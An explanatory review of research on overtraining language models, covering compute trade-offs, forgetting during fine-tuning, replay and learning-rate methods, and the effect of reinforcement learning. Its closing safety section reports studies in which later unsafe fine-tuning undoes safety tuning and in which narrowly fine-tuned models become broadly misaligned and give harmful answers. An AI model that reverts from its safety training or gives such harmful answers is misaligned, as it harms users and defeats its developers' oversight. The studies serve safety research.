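Training a model takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for every token of training text, and running it takes roughly 2 per parameter for every token it processes. By this estimate, Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train and Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³, about a fifth more. But Chinchilla needs 140 billion operations to process each token, while Llama 3 8B needs 16 billion. After about 1 trillion tokens of use, Llama 3 8B has therefore taken less compute in total, including training.

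This only makes sense if the small model is good enough to replace a larger one, so the finding by Sardana and co-workers on base loss mattered. In 2024, Gadre and co-workers reported similar behaviour and fitted scaling laws for overtrained models. These formulas predict loss from model size and the amount of training text.

Repeated sampling strengthens the case for small models. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is

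1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A small model that is right 5% of the time has a 75% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 27 attempts, while a larger model that is right 30% of the time has a 51% chance in two attempts. If both sets of attempts cost the same, the small model is the better choice, as long as the user can recognise the correct answer.

Roberts and colleagues added this effect to the Chinchilla scaling law and fitted the result to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. For fixed budgets for training and running the model, the best choice was always a smaller model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio implies.

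They then fine-tuned all the models on three question-answering datasets. The recommended number of tokens per parameter fell somewhat, which they took as consistent with the 2025 finding, but stayed well above the Chinchilla level. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, the best overtrained model scored 8.2% with about 27 attempts at each question. It had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 tokens per parameter. The best model near the Chinchilla ratio, with 455 million parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter, scored 3.4% with about two attempts at each question.

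This is useful evidence about cost, but a limited test of catastrophic overtraining. Roberts and colleagues used the same fine-tuning learning rate for every model and tested each model only on the task it was fine-tuned for, so they would have missed any loss of general abilities. Much of the small model's advantage also comes from its extra attempts, so the best budget could be quite different for a chatbot that gives one answer to each question.

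### Counting the loss after fine-tuning

A developer who cares about the fine-tuned model should consider forgetting as well as base loss. As in the 2025 noise experiments, more pre-training improves the fine-tuned model only while it lowers base loss by more than it increases forgetting. The following invented example is for a model with 1 billion parameters, with both measured on general text.

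| Pre-training tokens | Change in base loss | Change in forgetting | Change in loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 trillion | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| 2 to 4 trillion | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| 4 to 8 trillion | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

The base model performs best after 8 trillion tokens, but the developer should stop at around 4 trillion. That is still 4,000 tokens per parameter, 200 times the Chinchilla ratio.

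The two numbers are so far apart because the Chinchilla ratio assumes the model's size can still be chosen, whereas the inflection point applies to a model whose size is already fixed. OLMo-1B reached its inflection point at about 125 times its Chinchilla budget. Taken at face value, the 2025 result implies that the developers should have cut the run by about a sixth.

If developers went back to 20 tokens per parameter, the compute that trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens could instead train a model with about 12 billion parameters on 245 billion tokens. The larger model would probably be better before and after fine-tuning, but it would cost 12 times as much to run, and overtraining is meant to avoid that expense.

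In the arXiv version, Springer and colleagues argued that demand for small, cheap models, and for systems that do more computation when answering, would push developers to get more out of the same number of parameters. They expected this pressure to make catastrophic overtraining worse. They seem right about the incentives, but developers can respond without cutting tokens, for example by changing the learning-rate schedule or the fine-tuning method. When Patil and colleagues mixed a fixed share of pre-training text into the fine-tuning of OLMo-1B, the late checkpoints degraded less and still learned the new task well.

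A sensible change for now would be to fine-tune checkpoints during pre-training, with the learning rate tuned for each, and to watch for the point where the results stop improving. This takes little compute, since 200,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each come to 200 million tokens, less than 0.01% of a 3-trillion-token run. Developers would need to repeat the measurement at several neighbouring checkpoints, since one bad score may be noise, and to lower the pre-training learning rate briefly before each test so that the checkpoint resembles the model they plan to release.

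## What does it mean for choosing a base model and for instruction and safety fine-tuning?

The 2025 experiments do not support choosing a smaller model for fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues compared checkpoints of the same model and never tested whether a smaller model takes fine-tuning better than a larger one. They saw the decline at 1 billion parameters and not at 7 billion. The technology news site VentureBeat nonetheless concluded from the result that firms fine-tuning an open model would probably get a more reliable product from "lower parameter models trained on less material".

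When a small and a large model are trained on the same amount of text, the small one is usually more overtrained because it gets more tokens per parameter. A firm worried about overtraining would do better to choose the larger one.

The advice to prefer less pre-training makes more sense for choosing between checkpoints from a single run than between models from different developers. A firm that has settled on OLMo-1B could reasonably fine-tune both the 2.3-trillion-token and 3-trillion-token checkpoints and keep the better result. The gap between the two checkpoints was only 2% or 3%, and models from different developers can easily differ by more.

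Many developers publish only the finished model, so users cannot choose an earlier checkpoint. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) ask developers to also release the model as it stood before the final learning-rate decay, along with the optimiser's state. In their experiments with 150-million-parameter models, including the specialist data in that final phase worked far better than fine-tuning afterwards, which would have needed 2.8 times as much instruction data, 6.4 times as much mathematics or 9.9 times as much code to reach the same loss. They think separate fine-tuning does worse because it resets the optimiser and raises the learning rate again. Their results fit Yano and colleagues' finding that models pre-trained without learning-rate decay adapt better. Kotha and Liang did not test their proposal on a released model.

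### Why base benchmarks can pick the wrong model

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where the base model with the best benchmark scores was not the best after fine-tuning. A firm that ranks candidates by their scores before fine-tuning could therefore choose the wrong one. Weight decay, which is separate from learning-rate decay, shrinks every weight at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a strength setting, λ. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and the usual λ of 0.1, each step removes 0.004% of every weight.

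The researchers pre-trained groups of models that differed only in λ, then fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning problems with worked solutions. The table shows three versions of OLMo-2-1B, each trained on 140 tokens per parameter.

| λ | Pre-training loss | Base model's accuracy on general benchmarks | Rank on reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% | 3rd |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% | 1st |
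| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% | 2nd |

Anyone choosing by loss or benchmark accuracy would have picked the model that ended up worst at reasoning. Han and colleagues used one fine-tuning learning rate for these models, which could have favoured some over others. But they also tried three learning rates on models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and higher weight decay still gave better results.

Models with lower loss still tended to perform better after fine-tuning, so base benchmarks are useful for drawing up a shortlist. The models that learned the new tasks best also sometimes forgot more. This is evidence about misranking, not catastrophic overtraining, because 140 tokens per parameter is far below the 2,500 at which OLMo-1B declined. Han and colleagues suggest that in heavily overtrained models, the benefit of lower loss may outweigh that of adapting more easily.

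Random seeds can also make pre-training loss a poor guide to how well a base model will fine-tune. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on artificial data about the positions of cities, changing only the random seeds that set the starting weights and the order of the data. The final losses were within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned each model to compare angles between cities in the same region and tested it on questions that mixed regions. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 models with the lowest pre-training loss, only two were among the 15 that generalised well, about as many as a random draw would give.

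Most of these models, including many that failed on mixed regions, did well on new questions of the kind they had been fine-tuned on, so a test set that closely resembles the fine-tuning data would not have revealed the difference. Real language models may vary less from seed to seed than these tiny ones, but the result is another reason to be cautious about interpreting a decline seen in a single pre-training run.

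### Comparing candidates by fine-tuning them

A better comparison is to fine-tune every shortlisted model on the firm's own data at several learning rates, then measure performance on both the new task and the general abilities the product still needs. Each run gives one point on a graph of task gain against forgetting. A model's best trade-offs, called its Pareto frontier, are the points where no other run of that model does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

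The following scores are invented. Model A is the better base model.

| Fine-tuning learning rate | A: new task | A: general abilities | B: new task | B: general abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40 | 62 | 40 | 60 |
| Low | 54 | 61 | 55 | 59 |
| Medium | 63 | 56 | 64 | 58 |
| High | 67 | 49 | 68 | 55 |

At the low rate, A keeps its lead in general abilities and is almost as good as B at the task. If the firm needs a task score above 60, it has to use a higher rate, and then B is better on both measures. A test at one learning rate would not have shown this. The firm should also compare the models' final scores, not just how much each forgets, since a model that forgets more can still finish ahead if it started far enough ahead.

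The general tests should include requests that need both old and new abilities. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy on mathematics from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about answer format. Across the models in that study, general scores fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. A loss this large would matter far more to most firms than the few points that separated the OLMo-1B checkpoints.

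### Lower learning rates

The easiest way to reduce the harm is to fine-tune at a lower learning rate. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on specialist subjects and found that a lower rate greatly reduced the loss of general abilities, with comparable performance on the subject. They recommend trying a low rate first. For a better balance between general and specialist performance, they suggest TALR, which gives tokens different weights in the training loss.

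Other experiments found a larger downside to it. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on Galician. The task score is based on comparing the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

| Method | Score on Galician | Average change on four general benchmarks (points) |
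|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 50.0% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.0% | −14.3 |
| Low learning rate | 77.5% | −0.7 |
| FINCH | 90.0% | −2.4 |

The low learning rate prevented nearly all the forgetting but reduced the improvement in Galician by about 30%. FINCH, the paper's own method, adapts the learning rate to the loss during training. It kept the whole improvement and avoided most of the forgetting, so a uniformly low rate is not always the best compromise.

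A low learning rate can even make things worse when training is short. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through a set of reasoning examples. Its score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following, fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher of two learning rates, but to 40.5% at a rate five times lower. A second pass at the lower rate made up most of the shortfall in competition mathematics but left IFEval at 41.6%.

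Unlike these three studies, the 2025 paper compared shorter and longer pre-training and found much the same trade-off as in the Galician result.

### Mixing in pre-training data

Replay means adding general text of the kind used in pre-training to the fine-tuning data. Developers have mostly used it to prevent forgetting, but Kotha and Liang found that it can also improve performance on the new task. They trained 150-million-parameter models on up to 4 billion tokens of web text and 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, tuning the learning rate and the number of passes through the specialist data. Fine-tuning without replay would have needed 1.09 to 1.87 times as much specialist data to match the results of the best replay fraction, depending on the subject, or up to about 7.5 million tokens instead of 4 million.

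They also tested replay on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Mixing general instruction data into web navigation training raised accuracy by up to 4.5% from a baseline of 32.9%. Mixing general text into 200 million tokens of Basque raised accuracy on Basque common-sense questions by up to 2%. In the small models, replay helped most when the specialist material had been absent from pre-training, and stopped helping when most of it had already appeared there.

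If a fraction ρ of the training steps uses replayed data, fine-tuning takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps. Replaying data in a quarter of the steps therefore increases the total by a third, and replaying it in half of them doubles the total. The firm also needs suitable data to replay. Meta has not released Llama's pre-training text, so Kotha and Liang used public substitutes, which evidently worked well enough.

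Kotha and Liang did not measure forgetting or vary the length of pre-training. Patil and colleagues did both, on the 2025 paper's own model and instruction datasets. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with constant replay, which gave pre-training and instruction data equal weight throughout, and with loss smoothing, which starts with the pre-training objective and gradually replaces it. At each step, smoothing minimises

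(1 − α) × pre-training loss + α × instruction loss,

where α rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. They tried ramps of 16, 64 and 128 steps, in runs of 141 steps for Anthropic-HH and 483 for TULU.

The study covered seven OLMo-1B checkpoints, from 1.4 trillion to 3.1 trillion tokens, with three learning rates and three random data orders for each method. Three of the checkpoints lie beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, compared with only one in the 2025 paper, so the decline under ordinary fine-tuning is now less likely to be due to a single unusual checkpoint. With smoothing, performance held steady or improved. The best overall result on TULU came from the last checkpoint, which was expected to be the most damaged.

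This is the strongest reason not to reject a base model just because it is overtrained. The same checkpoint can be a poor choice under one fine-tuning method and the best choice under another. But the evidence comes from one small model. Patil and colleagues also tried fewer learning rates than Springer and colleagues, so a finer search might have improved the results of ordinary fine-tuning somewhat.

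Smoothing requires pre-training data or a substitute, extra computation at the start, and a choice of ramp length. If each smoothed step also processes a batch of pre-training text as large as the instruction batch, a 64-step ramp adds about 13% to the computation for the TULU run. Patil and colleagues found in small image classifiers that smoothing for too long can limit learning of the new task. In a larger image model, accuracy on the original task was 14% after ordinary fine-tuning on a new style of image, 50% with smoothing over the first 5% of training, and 79% with smoothing over the first quarter. Accuracy on the new images was about 76% in every case.

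### Would reinforcement learning do less damage?

The 2025 overtraining paper did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's Pareto frontier, the best trade-offs it achieved between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new task while scores on older abilities stayed nearly constant. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar task scores only by losing older abilities, most severely in mathematics.

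Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning stays closer to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one form 30% of the time, correctly in another form 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. The smallest change that makes it always right keeps the two correct forms in the same 3:1 ratio, at 75% and 25%. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at this solution. Supervised examples written entirely in the second form would push the model towards always using that form.

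They measured this distance as the KL divergence between the two models' answers on the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. In the classifier, how far the weights moved explained much less of the variation, even when they counted movement in sensitive directions more heavily (58%). This is a problem for any account of forgetting that relies only on how far the weights move and how sharp the model is.

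The source of the training answers seems to matter more than the algorithm. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved older abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. In the image classifier, supervised fine-tuning on outputs from a model already trained by reinforcement learning did so too. A firm might therefore get some of the benefit by generating several answers with the base model and fine-tuning on the correct ones. It would need a reliable way to check the answers and extra computation to generate them.

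Reinforcement learning would probably also do less damage to an overtrained model, but this is an inference, because Shenfeld and colleagues did not compare checkpoints from different stages of pre-training. The plateau in *EvoLM* does not settle the question, because its models had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

### Safety fine-tuning

Developers use safety fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful answers. Long pre-training could make safety tuning degrade the model's other abilities more, make it less effective, or make it easier for later fine-tuning to undo. A model could have any one of these problems without the others.

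The 2025 paper offers some evidence on lost abilities. After training on Anthropic-HH, which includes examples of both harmless and helpful replies, the later OLMo-1B checkpoint did worse on ARC than the earlier one. Replay and loss smoothing should reduce this loss of ability, since Patil and colleagues used the same dataset.

In their 2025 paper, Springer and colleagues did not measure whether longer pretraining makes safety tuning less effective. They did not count refusals or score the harmfulness of replies, and a fine-tuned model could write slightly worse answers but still refuse dangerous requests just as reliably.

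Han and colleagues tested safety directly by fine-tuning their models on 20,000 general instructions plus 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then using another model to score the harmfulness of the tuned models' replies to 100 malicious prompts. Models pre-trained with more weight decay generally learned the safety task better, as they did the other tasks. So pre-training choices can affect how well safety tuning works, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of token count.

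The most relevant evidence on undoing safety tuning comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). Ji, Wang and colleagues took checkpoints of TinyLlama, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training, close to the range in which OLMo-1B began to decline. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the safety of its answers. The more pre-training a checkpoint had, the faster its safety score fell at first and the more slowly it fell afterwards. They saw the same pattern when they trained the models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

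Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more when the pair is pulled. In their theory, each spring's stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset, so the spring for the enormous pre-training set stretches very little and the one for the small safety set stretches a lot. More pre-training data widens the difference. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the examples that conflict most with the aligned model's predictions do more to trigger the reversion, which suggests that a firm could protect safety by screening its fine-tuning data.

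The TinyLlama result is a reason for concern, but it rests on three checkpoints from a single run of one small model. Differences in learning rate between the checkpoints could explain part of the pattern, as with OLMo-1B. A faster initial fall also does not necessarily mean the model ends up less safe. Ji and colleagues also found that larger models reverted faster, in tests of Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. A larger model trained on the same amount of text has fewer tokens per parameter, so that ratio is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

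Elasticity and catastrophic overtraining also seem to conflict. More pre-training makes a model's original behavior harder to change, according to the elasticity theory, but makes the model lose more of its abilities in fine-tuning, according to the 2025 paper. Both could be true if a model can return to its old way of answering dangerous requests while becoming worse at science questions, but neither team measured both effects in the same models.

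*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) uses "overtrained" to mean too much fine-tuning rather than too much pre-training. Schreiber and Goldstein studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Of 12 open models, two showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had nearly mastered the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate checkpoints were unavailable to the researchers, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.
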